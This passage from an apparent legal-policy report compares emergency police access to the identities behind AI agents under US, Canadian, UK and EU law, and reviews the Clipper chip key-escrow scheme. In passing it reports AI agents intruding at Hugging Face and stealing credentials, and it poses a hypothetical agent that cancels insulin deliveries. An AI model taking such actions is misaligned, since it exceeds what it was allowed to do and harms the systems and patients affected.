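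Congress did some of this for FISA in 2024. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, summarises the changes. Applicants must include evidence in the target's favour and certify that the application is accurate and complete. The court can appoint several outside experts in a case, and employees who deliberately mislead it face mandatory discipline. For lookups of identity records, a judge could also compare the officer's account with the record holder's log.

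Hindsight can bias later review but not advance approval. By the time the judge reads the application, the officer knows what the surveillance found, and none of the three statutes requires the applicant to leave the results out. If the surveillance helped find a kidnapped child, few judges would want to call it unjustified, even if the officer had been guessing. A sensible search that found nothing may look reckless.

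The usual answer is to record the officer's reasons before anyone knows the result. The officer could enter them in a timestamped system that blocks later changes, and the judge could rule on that entry before seeing anything else. FISA requires only part of this, because the Attorney General must tell the judge about the decision at the start but need not give the reasons then. Two sentences typed before an opening would be enough to show whether the officer knew of a real danger.

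The remedies are harder to fix. Excluding evidence hurts the police only if they want to use it in court. In 2025 the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information, although it had targeted between 500 and 999 people with electronic surveillance orders. The threat of exclusion matters more in ordinary criminal cases. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by the end of the year, and prosecutors reported another 1,217 convictions from earlier wiretaps. But an officer trying to stop an AI agent during an attack may not be thinking about a trial, and is then less likely to worry about having evidence excluded.

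FISA's broad ban on use addresses part of this objection, because it also stops officials from acting on the information outside court. Notice helps too, since a person who learns about an unjustified search can complain or sue. Both safeguards depend on enforcement, and FISA makes the Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance, responsible for checking compliance with the ban.

These remedies would matter even more for identity records. A judge who refuses an application on the second day can stop a wiretap that is still running, but opening an identity record takes only seconds. By then the police have known the principal's name for two days and may have passed it to other agencies or to the victim. The judge could order them to delete it and notify the principal, and could refer a dishonest officer for punishment. Section 3125 provides for punishment only if the officer knowingly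 fails to apply, and it does not provide for deletion or notice.

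## Emergency access in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

American police who trace a network address in an emergency never have to tell the person they traced. Canada's emergency wiretap law did not require police to notify the people they wiretapped either, and the Supreme Court struck it down for that reason in 2012. Britain notifies hardly anyone, but a senior judge must examine every urgent interception warrant within a few working days. The European Union's rule is the newest. It is also the most relevant to tracing AI agents, because it lets police demand a customer's name from a company in another country and get it within eight hours.

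### R. v. Tse

A woman whose father had apparently been kidnapped began getting calls from him saying that his captors wanted a ransom. The police used section 184.4 of the Criminal Code to start intercepting private calls without going to a judge first. About 24 hours later they obtained an ordinary authorisation from a judge and continued. The six accused argued that section 184.4 violated the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects everyone in Canada against unreasonable searches. The trial judge agreed, and the prosecution appealed.

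In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Tse* (2012), all nine judges accepted that police may sometimes wiretap before going to a judge. Canadian courts presume that a search without prior approval is unreasonable, but a serious and immediate danger can justify one. An officer needed reasonable grounds to believe that no judge could approve the wiretap in time and that it was immediately necessary to prevent serious harm. The officer could intercept only communications in which the likely perpetrator or the victim took part. An honest belief was not enough without supporting facts, whereas an American company may disclose data on good faith alone.

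Section 184.4 set no deadline, but the Court found that its conditions still limited how long police could listen without authorisation. The longer they listen, the harder it is to claim that they could not have reached a judge. Because a written application can take hours or even days to prepare, the Court also ruled that police could apply orally for a special 36-hour authorisation. The trial judge had seemed to think that an application for one could take minutes, but the Supreme Court called this "highly unrealistic" and let police keep the power to start listening without authorisation.

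The judges struck down the law because it did not require anyone to tell people that the police had intercepted their calls. If officers chase a suspect into a house or force a door after an emergency call, the people inside know about it and can complain. The target of a wiretap finds out only if prosecutors use the recordings, and many investigations never lead to a trial. The judges adopted a group of defence lawyers' argument that notice "stands almost alone as an external safeguard" against secret wiretaps without a warrant. Notice would also not delay the police, since they could send it after the emergency was over.

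There was no evidence of widespread abuse. The prosecution had filed statements from seven police forces, representing about 25,000 officers, and the trial judge found that many forces required approval by very senior officers, who had used the power responsibly. The Court still struck down the section because it lacked a check from outside the police. Parliament could choose a safeguard other than notice if it worked as well.

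The Court did not require limits on how police could use the recordings, or reports to Parliament, though it would have welcomed the reports. It also declined to require detailed records at the time, because officers responding to a kidnapping have more urgent work. That reasoning is much weaker for identity records, because the record holder's computer can keep the log. Notice is also less useful without such a log, since a person who learns that the police looked up her name can hardly challenge the decision if nobody recorded the reasons for it.

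### Parliament's repair

The Court gave Parliament 12 months to fix the law, and Parliament did so about two weeks before the deadline. Under the Government of Canada's *Response to the Supreme Court of Canada Decision in R. v. Tse Act* (2013), the authorities must notify the target in writing within 90 days of the interception. A judge can extend the 90-day period by up to three years at a time while an investigation continues or, in cases of terrorism or organised crime, even after it has ended. The Act does not limit the number of extensions, so some targets may wait a very long time.

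Parliament also made three changes the Court had not required. It limited the power to a fixed list of offences and required annual public reports on how often police use it, how long each interception lasts, how many people they notify and how many convictions follow. It also restricted the power to police officers. The judges had been uneasy that the old section covered all "peace officers", a category that includes mayors and bailiffs.

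The amended section, unchanged as of June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Criminal Code*, 2013), still does not require a judge to review each emergency wiretap afterwards, whereas American law requires a review within days. A Canadian judge may see the case if the police want to keep listening, prosecutors use the recordings or a notified target complains. If the police stop after six hours and charge nobody, a judge will review the wiretap only if the target complains.

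The Canadian power also covers serious harm to property, so it could apply to some attacks by AI agents that don't endanger anyone's life. But the Supreme Court's examples of significant property were a bridge, a building and a home, and it is unclear whether a company's customer database would count. Parliament also replaced "unlawful act" with "offence", and when an agent does damage by accident, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, there may be no offence by anyone.

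### Bill C-22 and urgent requests for names

Section 184.4 covers communications but not the name on an account. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court decided that police need lawful authority to get subscriber data from an internet provider. Canadian providers have since generally insisted on a court order, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Proposed changes to laws on timely access to information*. The only order available was designed for much more sensitive material, such as emails and bank records, and can take time to get.

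Bill C-22, the government's "lawful access" bill, would create a quicker order for subscriber data and let officers act without it in an emergency. Clause 14 of the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), as the House of Commons passed it in June, would allow an officer to "seize any subscriber information" if the conditions for an order exist but exigent circumstances make it impracticable to obtain one. To meet those conditions, the officer needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has committed or will commit a federal offence and that the information will help investigate it.

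The bill fits AI agents better than the American statute does. It applies to anyone who "provides services to the public", so a chatbot company would be covered whether or not it resembles an email provider. Subscriber information includes pseudonyms, account numbers and whatever identifies the "devices, equipment or things" a customer uses with the service, which could plausibly include an agent's identifier. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who testified on the bill, worries about this breadth. In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, Geist (2026) notes that justice officials confirmed the bill could cover a daycare centre, and that reasonable suspicion is the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law. He wanted Parliament to limit the order to telecommunications companies, a limit that would probably have excluded most holders of agents' identity records.

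The bill does not define exigent circumstances. The Justice Department understands them to include a danger of death or serious injury, or an immediate danger that someone will destroy evidence. The danger to evidence could matter a lot for agents, since some run for only a few minutes and leave little behind. But Canadian police can already demand that a company preserve data without handing it over. If the company can preserve the logs, the risk of losing them is a poor reason to open the identity record before a judge has reviewed the case.

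It is also unclear how fast the power would work. Clause 14 sets no time limit for the company, and the word "seize" fits paper records better than a database that only the company's staff can search. The Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Recommendations on Bill C22* (2026) says that most providers can answer the occasional truly urgent request in much less than 24 hours. It makes this point while objecting to a different part of the bill, which would let police demand a yes-or-no answer on whether a telecommunications company serves a particular person or account, with as little as 24 hours to reply. Smaller providers do not have staff on duty at weekends. A written demand of this kind would at least leave a record, which the FBI's "sneak peeks" did not.

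Most large AI companies are foreign, which limits the bill's effect. A Canadian judge could authorise police to ask a company abroad for subscriber data, but the company could refuse. The bill would also confirm that police may accept information a company volunteers, which forces have been unsure about since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, that clarification might be more useful than the emergency power, because OpenAI could send a name before police knew whom to ask about.

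### The safeguards in the Canadian bill

The emergency clause does not require a judge to review the seizure within a set time, or anyone to notify the customer. The Justice Department answers that courts can review the seizure later and exclude the evidence, dismiss the charges or find police misconduct. The Supreme Court considered much the same argument in *Tse* and found it inadequate, because people who never go to trial cannot bring a challenge there.

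A court might still uphold the clause, because *Tse* depended partly on how intrusive wiretaps are, and intercepting a phone call reveals far more than looking up a name. But the Court's point about secrecy applies equally to a lookup, because a customer cannot see an officer reading her record at an AI company. The bill also gives the power to "peace officers" and other public officers, although the judges' doubts about that wide category had led Parliament to narrow the wiretap law in 2013.

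The Senate's national security committee voted 7 to 6 to add one check to the bill, an annual report on the use of subscriber information orders (Geist (2026), *Doubling Down on Metadata*). CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, had asked for record-keeping as well as public reports. The full Senate passed the amended bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026 and sent it back to the House of Commons (Geist (2026), *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The next day the government gave notice that it would reject the reporting requirement, which by then also covered the emergency powers (Geist (2026), *Removing the Guardrails*). If it succeeds, Canadians will have yearly figures on emergency wiretaps but perhaps none on emergency access to identity records.

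The bill would also require some providers to keep metadata, such as records of which device connected and when, for up to six months. Geist warns that this could let police reconstruct where millions of people had been. Public safety officials want providers to keep data they do not keep today, including some they do not collect. The Senate voted 38 to 32 against limiting retention to data companies already collect.

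Six months of connection records might well help to trace an agent through a series of borrowed accounts, as investigators had to do after the Hugging Face intrusion. But the records would cover everybody, and the emergency clause would work without them. The government also wants to remove the senators' requirement that every obligation the cabinet imposes by regulation be "necessary and proportionate", partly because it says the cabinet must already consider necessity and proportionality. Even if the House agrees quickly, the emergency power would take effect only a year after the bill becomes law.

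### Urgent warrants in the United Kingdom

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an interception warrant normally needs approval from both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant alone, but the commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after it was issued.

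A warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week before the commissioner's deadline of three working days, because Good Friday, the weekend and Easter Monday do not count. The Act does not define an urgent need, so the person who issues the warrant decides whether there is one.

If the commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, it ends and cannot be renewed, and the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected, or let it keep the material under conditions. The agency can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, to reconsider. Whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, whereas an American wiretap that a judge refuses to approve afterwards counts as illegal from the start.

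The British commissioner's power to order the destruction of a name would nevertheless be very useful for identity records, because such an order immediately affects what the police can do with the name, whether or not there is ever a trial. A commissioner could also let the police keep the name under conditions, such as allowing them to use it to warn the agent's principal but not to open a wider investigation.

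The Act uses a different procedure for names. A subscriber's name is "communications data", which police can normally get only with the approval of an independent office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. In urgent cases, a designated senior officer can approve the request. That approval lapses after three days, but no Judicial Commissioner has to confirm it, and the time limit has little effect once the police have the name.

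Inspectors from the commissioner's office check how public authorities use these powers, but an inspector who visits once a year and reads a sample of requests may miss a dishonest one. The Act also makes it a crime for an official to knowingly or recklessly obtain communications data from a telecommunications operator without lawful authority. American prosecutors declined to charge the FBI agents who asked phone companies for records without any paperwork, but British law might have covered what those agents did.

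Few targets ever learn that they were under surveillance. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell a person about an error only if it caused that person significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. A breach of the person's human rights is not enough by itself. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal, but most people have no reason to suspect it.

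Britain's urgent wiretaps might satisfy the principle in *Tse* because a judge reviews each one, even if the target never learns of it. No judge automatically reviews urgent requests for names, and there is no general duty to notify the target, so oversight depends on inspections. Parliament requires the commissioner to publish yearly statistics, including the number of warrants that the commissioners considered and approved.

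### The EU's eight-hour order

Police in one EU country used to need the help of another country's authorities to compel a company there to hand over data, which could take months. Since 18 August 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, has let them send an order directly to the company's office or legal representative. A company from outside the EU that offers covered services in the EU must appoint a representative to receive such orders. Denmark does not take part in the regulation.

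A company normally has ten days to answer. In an emergency it must send the data without undue delay and within eight hours. National authorities can fine a company up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, so disclosure is compulsory, unlike under the American emergency exception. The company can object that an order is incomplete, contains obvious errors or is impossible to carry out, but the authorities do not have to convince it that there is an emergency.

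Who must approve an order depends on the data. A judge must approve orders for messages and most traffic data in advance, even in an emergency. A prosecutor's approval is enough for subscriber data, and for network addresses and connection times that police request only to identify a user. In an emergency, police can send an order for this second group of data without approval if there is no time to get it and their national law would let them do the same in a domestic case.

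The police must then seek approval within 48 hours, but the regulation sets no deadline for the judge or prosecutor to decide. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, the police must withdraw the order at once and "delete or otherwise restrict the use" of the data. The police could therefore comply without deleting the name, for example by keeping it in a locked file.

A prosecutor may not be independent enough for this task. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot authorise access to traffic and location data, because he is not neutral. That ruling did not cover names, which the Court treats as less sensitive. But in some countries the person who checks an emergency order may be working on the same case as the officer who sent it.

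### What counts as an emergency

The regulation covers an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. It also covers threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, but only where disrupting or destroying it would put people in imminent danger. The danger can arise indirectly, through serious harm to basic supplies or to the core functions of the state.

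The second part suits AI agents well, because an agent can endanger thousands of people without threatening anyone in particular. If an agent starts changing the chemical doses at a waterworks, the police do not have to show who would drink the water. Copying the waterworks' customer list would not count as an emergency, and neither would the break-in at the Ohio payroll company or the Hugging Face intrusion, so on this point the European trigger is narrower than the American one for emergency tracing.

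### Early experience and criticism

The regulation had applied for less than four months by early December 2026. The European Commission must publish annual figures starting in August 2027, and its full evaluation is due two years after that. Until the figures appear, outsiders cannot tell how often police skip prior approval or how often a judge later refuses it.

The main criticisms date from the negotiations, when privacy groups objected that a company would have to hand over data even though no authority in its own country had checked the order. The final text requires police to notify that country's authorities of many orders for messages and traffic data, and those authorities can object, but it does not require notification of orders for names. Police in one country could therefore identify a journalist's source in another before anyone in the source's own government knew. The company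 can raise a concern about press freedom, but it would have to notice the problem within a few hours, from a form that may say little about the case.

An eight-hour deadline is also hard for a small company to meet. Canadian providers complained about a 24-hour deadline and would presumably object more strongly to this one. A two-person hosting firm that gets an order at midnight has to wake somebody up, check that the order is genuine and search the right records by 8 a.m. Tight deadlines also help forgers. To address this, the EU is using a secure computer network for exchanging orders, which should make a forged email much less convincing once police and companies all use it. The regulation allows other channels when the network is unavailable, so companies will still need a way to check orders sent through those channels.

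### An agent's identity record under the EU rule

Suppose the wholesaler whose four hundred insulin deliveries disappeared is in Belgium, and the company that runs the ordering agents has its European office in Dublin. Some patients have only two days of insulin left. At 20:00 on Friday the Belgian police send an order for the identity record behind the agent's credential, assuming Belgian law lets them do so without prior approval. The company must answer by 04:00 on Saturday. The police have until 20:00 on Sunday to ask a judge or prosecutor to approve the order.

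The rule fits this case closely. The police can send the order without knowing the customer's name, because an account name or another unique identifier is enough. They get the name and address but not the agent's conversations, and the regulation does not require the company to have collected anything about its other customers in advance. If the company were based in the United States, American law would probably still allow it to comply. Section 2702 bans giving customers' records to a "governmental entity", but that term covers only American federal, state and local bodies, so a US company may give a customer's name to the Belgian police.

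It is less certain that the regulation covers the company. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud host clearly qualifies. An AI company that keeps its customers' files and past conversations probably does too. One that receives an instruction, runs an agent for ten minutes and keeps nothing might not. A hospital that runs an agent for its own staff isn't offering a service to anyone, so the Belgian police would need some other power to question it.

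The order may also lead to the wrong company, because an agent's identity record is often split among several. The AI company can identify only a reseller, the reseller a software firm, and the software firm the hospital. The police need a separate order for each company, and each has eight hours to respond, so three companies could take a whole day without any of them being late. If one of them falls outside the regulation, the police may have to use the slower methods that the regulation replaced.

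The order is also limited to criminal proceedings. If the hospital's agent cancelled the insulin because of a software fault, there may be no crime to investigate, though the patients are in just as much danger. The police could reasonably suspect sabotage in the first hours, but once they learn that it was probably an accident, they may lose the power to demand the name of the one person who could correct the insulin orders.

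If the judge refuses approval on Monday, the regulation requires the issuing authority to delete the data or restrict its use, but the wholesaler will still know any name the police have already passed on. The police could reduce the damage by using the name only to reach the principal and stop the agent, and sharing it with anyone else only after approval.

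## The Clipper chip

A court can order a telephone company to hand over a call, but if the callers encrypted it, the company can provide only a scrambled signal. In 1993 the US government proposed to arrange access in advance. Manufacturers would build a government-designed encryption chip, known as Clipper, into telephones, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a key that could decrypt every call the chip encrypted. Police with a lawful wiretap could ask for both halves.

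Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts the plan's origin in his memoir *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES, then the standard civilian cipher. Officials worried that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative that would let wiretappers decrypt the calls. AT&T agreed to switch, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

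The White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993, and in February 1994 the government adopted it as a voluntary standard for calls, faxes and data sent over telephone lines.

### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with a cipher called Skipjack, which used 80-bit keys, while DES used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to try with Skipjack. The NSA kept Skipjack secret, partly so that nobody could build a version without the escrow feature.

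The Clipper system used three kinds of key. The two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, and all chips shared a family key.

The escrow agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, each held one of the two strings needed to reconstruct the unit key. To make the strings, a computer generated a random 80-bit string, A, and compared it with the unit key bit by bit. The second string, B, had a 1 wherever the two differed and a 0 wherever they matched. If the unit key began 1011 and A began 0110, B began 1101. Comparing A with B in the same way recovers the unit key, but either string alone is random and gives no information about the key.

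At the start of a call, each chip sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained:

- the session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits)
- the chip's unit number (32 bits)
- a checksum, computed partly from the session key, that let the receiving chip test whether the field was genuine (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted the whole field with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a field that passed the test. It did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check the encrypted session key directly and relied entirely on the checksum.

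Officers from both agencies had to be present in a secure room while a machine programmed about 120 chips an hour, and if one of them needed to step out, everybody had to leave. By March 1994 the agencies had escrowed keys for 17,000 chips, according to Oldehoeft (1994), in *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption*. The floppy disks that the officers took back to their safes paired each chip's unit number with half of its key, and did not need to identify the telephone's owner.

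### From an intercepted call to plaintext

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest account of a lawful decryption. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist, was one of its outside reviewers. The paper describes the procedures as of June 1994.

| Step | What happens | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The telephone company sends the suspect's calls to a monitoring site | A court order for the wiretap |
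| 2 | An agent hears noise and runs the call through a decrypt processor, a specially equipped PC, which removes the family-key layer and displays the unit number | No request to the escrow agencies yet |
| 3 | The police ask both agencies for their halves of the unit key | A certificate to each agency stating who is investigating, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration, the unit number and the processor's serial number; a government lawyer confirms the wiretap |
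| 4 | Two officers from each agency open a double-locked safe, copy the half-key to a disk and carry it to the monitoring site | An audit record of each removal, and numbered packages that show tampering |
| 5 | The officers check the processor's serial number and load the disks, and the processor combines the halves | The officers enter the wiretap's expiry date |
| 6 | The processor uses the unit key to recover the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call | The ordinary wiretap rules against listening to irrelevant conversations |
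| 7 | When the wiretap ends, the agent erases the unit key | A confirmation of the erasure to both agencies |

The unit key decrypted both sides of the conversation. It also decrypted earlier calls that the police had taped since the wiretap began, and every later call until they erased the key.

The designers wanted police to decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certificate. This would have been difficult with four officers carrying disks by hand, so the designers planned to send the half-keys electronically. Nobody knows how long a real request would have taken in 1994, since the agencies had not yet released a key.

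A judge had to approve the wiretap but not the release of the key. Once the agencies received a proper certificate, they were supposed to hand over their halves of the key without judging the case. The Justice Department, whose investigators would be asking for keys, wrote the procedures and was to audit them. A panel of specialists also pointed out in *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) that, under the department's rules, a defendant could not have wiretap evidence excluded merely because officials had broken the procedures for releasing keys.

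The confirmation in step 7 was a better idea. If the escrow agencies did not receive it soon after the court order expired, they had to notify the Justice Department. Unlike a judge who is never told that an emergency trace has begun, the agencies knew when to expect the document and could notice if it was missing.

Step 2 had a less obvious flaw. The processor displayed the unit number before anyone had made a request to the escrow agencies, so an official with a processor and access to the lines could recognise the same telephone from call to call without the agencies' knowledge. This added little to ordinary telephone surveillance, which already revealed telephone numbers. It could matter much more with AI agents. If any official can read the identifier on a sealed identity record, that official can follow an agent from service to service without opening the record.

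### Blaze's false field

In 1994 Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while sending an access field that was useless to the police. The NSA had given him a card containing Capstone, a more advanced version of Clipper designed for computers, and had agreed to let him publish what he learned.

He discovered that the card would test any field he gave it. A random 128-bit field has a 1 in 2^16 chance of having a correct 16-bit checksum. A computer could therefore try random fields on its own card until one passed, which took about 65,536 tries on average, and send that one to the other party. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message normally. Police who ran the field through their processor would get a meaningless unit number and no usable session key.

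Blaze's draft of May 1994 put the search at 28 minutes, and Denning and Smid put it at 42 later that year. Either delay would be far too long for someone waiting to make a telephone call but would hardly matter for an email. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone device had no connection for testing fields, and that later cards could lock up after too many failures.

A longer checksum would also have helped. At Blaze's slower speed, finding a match for a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years. But the session key, unit number and 16-bit checksum already filled the field, so the designers would have had to make the field bigger.

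The government replied on 2 June with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which pointed out that the trick did not help anyone read other people's messages. Government researchers had known that a user could defeat the access field and had accepted this because doing so took "substantial time and trouble". Anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably do something simpler, such as buying a device without escrow or encrypting the call a second time.

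This defence of the checksum was reasonable, but it weakened the case for the policy. If criminals had easier ways to avoid Clipper, the agencies would mostly hold keys to the calls of people who had no reason to avoid it.

### Why the policy failed

Clipper sold poorly from the start. AT&T, the only company to build a full product around the chip, told a government workshop in June 1994 that most of the product's sales were to the government. But officials kept promoting other forms of escrow for several more years, so the chip's poor sales do not explain why they eventually gave up.

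Cost and secrecy probably hurt the chip itself most. Each chip cost about $15 in lots of 10,000, and industry experts told Landau and colleagues that this would add about $60 to the price of a finished product. By contrast, encryption software cost almost nothing to copy. The government could not put Skipjack, the chip's cipher, into software because somebody would have taken the program apart and published the cipher, so keeping it secret forced buyers to pay for hardware. Five outside experts, including Denning, examined Skipjack and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but everyone else had to take their word for it until the NSA published the cipher in 1998.

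The best evidence on the wider policy comes from Jarvis and Martin's interviews with 11 people who took part in the dispute. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, their paper, concludes that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. A German company had little reason to buy an American product if the US government held the key. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow and the European Commission rejected it, which ended any hope of an international system. Officials also began to think that if foreigners were going to encrypt their messages anyway, it was better for them to use American products.

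Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper came out, agrees that the industry's argument worked but doubts that it was sound. He suggests that keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed in Turkey, subject to Turkish court orders. He says that nobody examined the companies' claim closely and that nobody would have trusted a market study from the NSA.

Free alternatives such as Pretty Good Privacy, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, seem to have had less influence. Several interviewees remembered it as too difficult for ordinary people to use. Commercial rivals were a bigger threat, and in 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market.

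Divided government made the policy harder to carry out but did not settle the dispute over it. Congress considered bills for and against escrow and passed none of them. Two federal judges ruled against the export controls the policy relied on, and another dismissed a similar challenge. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, said the papers the committee sent to senior officials never mentioned these cases as relevant.

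The evidence on distrust of the escrow agents is more mixed. Both agencies were in the executive branch, as was the FBI, and NIST ran the programme as well as holding half the keys. In 1996 the administration offered to let trusted private companies hold keys instead. It also promised easier exports to firms that worked on the new scheme, and more than fifty eventually joined an alliance to develop it. The policy still failed, so changing the key holders was not enough. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, nevertheless thought that public anger about privacy and the court rulings mattered most, and that industry had little influence.

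Eleven people recalling events from more than twenty years earlier are a small sample, and some of them had lobbied against escrow. But Baker, McConnell and Denning had worked on the government's side and also gave industry much of the credit, so the foreign-markets explanation does not rest only on the lobbyists' accounts. None of the 11 thought Blaze's discovery had been decisive, and the government was still pursuing escrow three years after he made it.

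### The general case against escrow

Two groups of computer scientists, with many members in common, argued that any system of this kind would be dangerous, however well it was designed. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) appeared while the US government was still promoting escrow. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) responded to new demands from American and British leaders for access to encrypted messages.

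The critics' basic objection is that escrow creates a second way to read a message that the sender cannot detect. A company will notice if it loses its own key, but not if its escrowed key is released to a corrupt official. The store of keys is also worth attacking, even if no single key in it is. Splitting the keys reduces this danger, though the 1997 report estimates that splitting a key in half at least doubles the escrow agents' costs.

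Escrow also keeps keys that a careful designer would destroy. Two telephones can agree on a key for one call and erase it when they hang up, so that nobody who steals a key later can decrypt a recording of the call. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. Escrow removes this protection because someone has to keep the means of recovering the key in case the police want it.

The scientists were especially worried about speed. For each request, a record holder would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, then recover the right key, send it securely and log its actions. American rules in 1997 allowed two hours for all of this, day or night, and a request could come from any of the country's thousands of police agencies. An employee with doubts about a request might not have time to resolve them.

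The 2015 report adds that rapid access makes it impractical to keep keys offline or divide them among several holders, as engineers normally do with their most valuable secrets. Clipper partly supports this. To meet the two-hour target, its designers planned to move the half-keys from disks in safes to computers that could send them over a network, though they expected to keep the keys split between two agencies.

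Escrow's defenders answered some of these objections. Clipper was voluntary, and most people's calls had no encryption, so a caller who bought a Clipper telephone would have gained protection against everyone except the government. Denning and Smid also pointed to the safeguards. No person ever needed to see a key, no officer could open a safe alone, and every request left a record at two agencies outside the police. Supporters argued that these safeguards would make an illegal wiretap easier to discover than one on an ordinary telephone.

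That last argument is good when escrow is compared with an unencrypted call, but much weaker when it is compared with encryption without escrow, which an illegal wiretapper could not read at all. Critics also doubted that escrow would stay voluntary. The FBI had argued in a secret 1992 report for banning encryption that it could not decrypt. Denning and Smid described the safeguards in detail but did not assess how well they would work, and Clipper never had enough users to test them.

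The defenders also argued that police would lose evidence without escrow. For years this looked wrong. In 2010, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Blaze explained that they could usually find a readable copy on a computer. By 2025, the federal courts' figures showed hundreds of wiretaps in which officials failed to decrypt what they intercepted. Baker's warning about criminals' use of strong encryption was therefore early, but it had a basis. The newer figures do not show how many of those investigations failed, or how many succeeded with evidence from a seized phone or an informant.

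### The 2024 breach of the telephone companies

In 1994 Congress passed a law requiring American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority could carry out wiretaps. The law required a permanent means of access, but not key escrow.

In the autumn of 2024 it emerged that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

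The scientists had warned about this kind of target in 2015, citing an earlier case in which Chinese hackers got into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which Chinese spies the Americans were watching. A list of wiretaps is valuable to a foreign intelligence service even if it never listens to the calls.

The 2024 breach is weaker evidence that the wiretap law let the hackers in. They had broken into much more of the companies' networks than the interception systems, and it is not publicly established that they got in through those systems. Telephone companies would also have kept call records even without the law. The breach shows more clearly the harm the systems could do once an intruder was inside. Encryption without escrow limited that harm, because a hacker who intercepted an end-to-end encrypted message could not read it. In December, CISA advised senior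 officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging apps.

A register of AI agents would have a similar list, because the log of opened records that guards against dishonest officers also shows whom the police are investigating. Someone who stole the log could warn a suspect, or learn that the police had not noticed his own activity. The log could identify each agent by a random number that only the record holder can match to a name. An outside reviewer could then count and question the openings without keeping a readable list of suspects.

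### Which objections apply to identities

The most serious objection to Clipper does not apply to an escrow of names, because a stolen name cannot be used to decrypt messages. The hospital's agent that cancelled the insulin deliveries could still use a new encryption key for each conversation and destroy it afterwards, so escrowing the hospital's name would not weaken forward secrecy.

This holds only if the escrow excludes the agent's own keys. The 1997 report says nobody should ever escrow a signing key, because anyone who recovers it can forge signatures. An official with a copy of the agent's signing key could cancel the insulin himself and leave a valid signature that points to the hospital. The hospital could also blame an official for something its agent did. Police need only the name of whoever is behind the signature.

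Evasion remains a problem, although it works differently. Two criminals could avoid Clipper by agreeing to use another cipher, without anyone else's consent. An agent usually has to deal with a stranger, who can insist on a registered identity. The medical wholesaler, for example, could refuse orders from any agent without one. Any agent that wanted to order openly would then have to register, whether it worked for an honest company or a fraudster. Intruders that steal credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would not have to register.

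Blaze's trick also has a counterpart here, because the wholesaler would have to know that a sealed record contained a real identity without reading it, much as the receiving chip had to accept an encrypted key it could not read. The organisation that checked the hospital's identity can digitally sign the sealed record, and a modern signature is practically impossible to guess, unlike Clipper's 16-bit checksum. But the signature proves only that somebody did the check, so it would not expose a straw principal.

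Attacks on the store are as much a concern for names as for keys, and they do more lasting harm because a person cannot easily change her name and address, while a company can replace a stolen key. How much risk escrow adds depends on who already holds the records. An AI company normally has its customers' billing details, so sealing them might even make them safer, but copying every company's records into one national register would create a new target.

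Insiders and hurried employees are also as dangerous in tracing AI agents as they were with Clipper. A mistaken disclosure is harder to undo, because officials could erase a Clipper unit key but cannot make an officer forget a name. A two-hour limit that leaves no time to question a request would therefore be harder to justify for identities than for keys.

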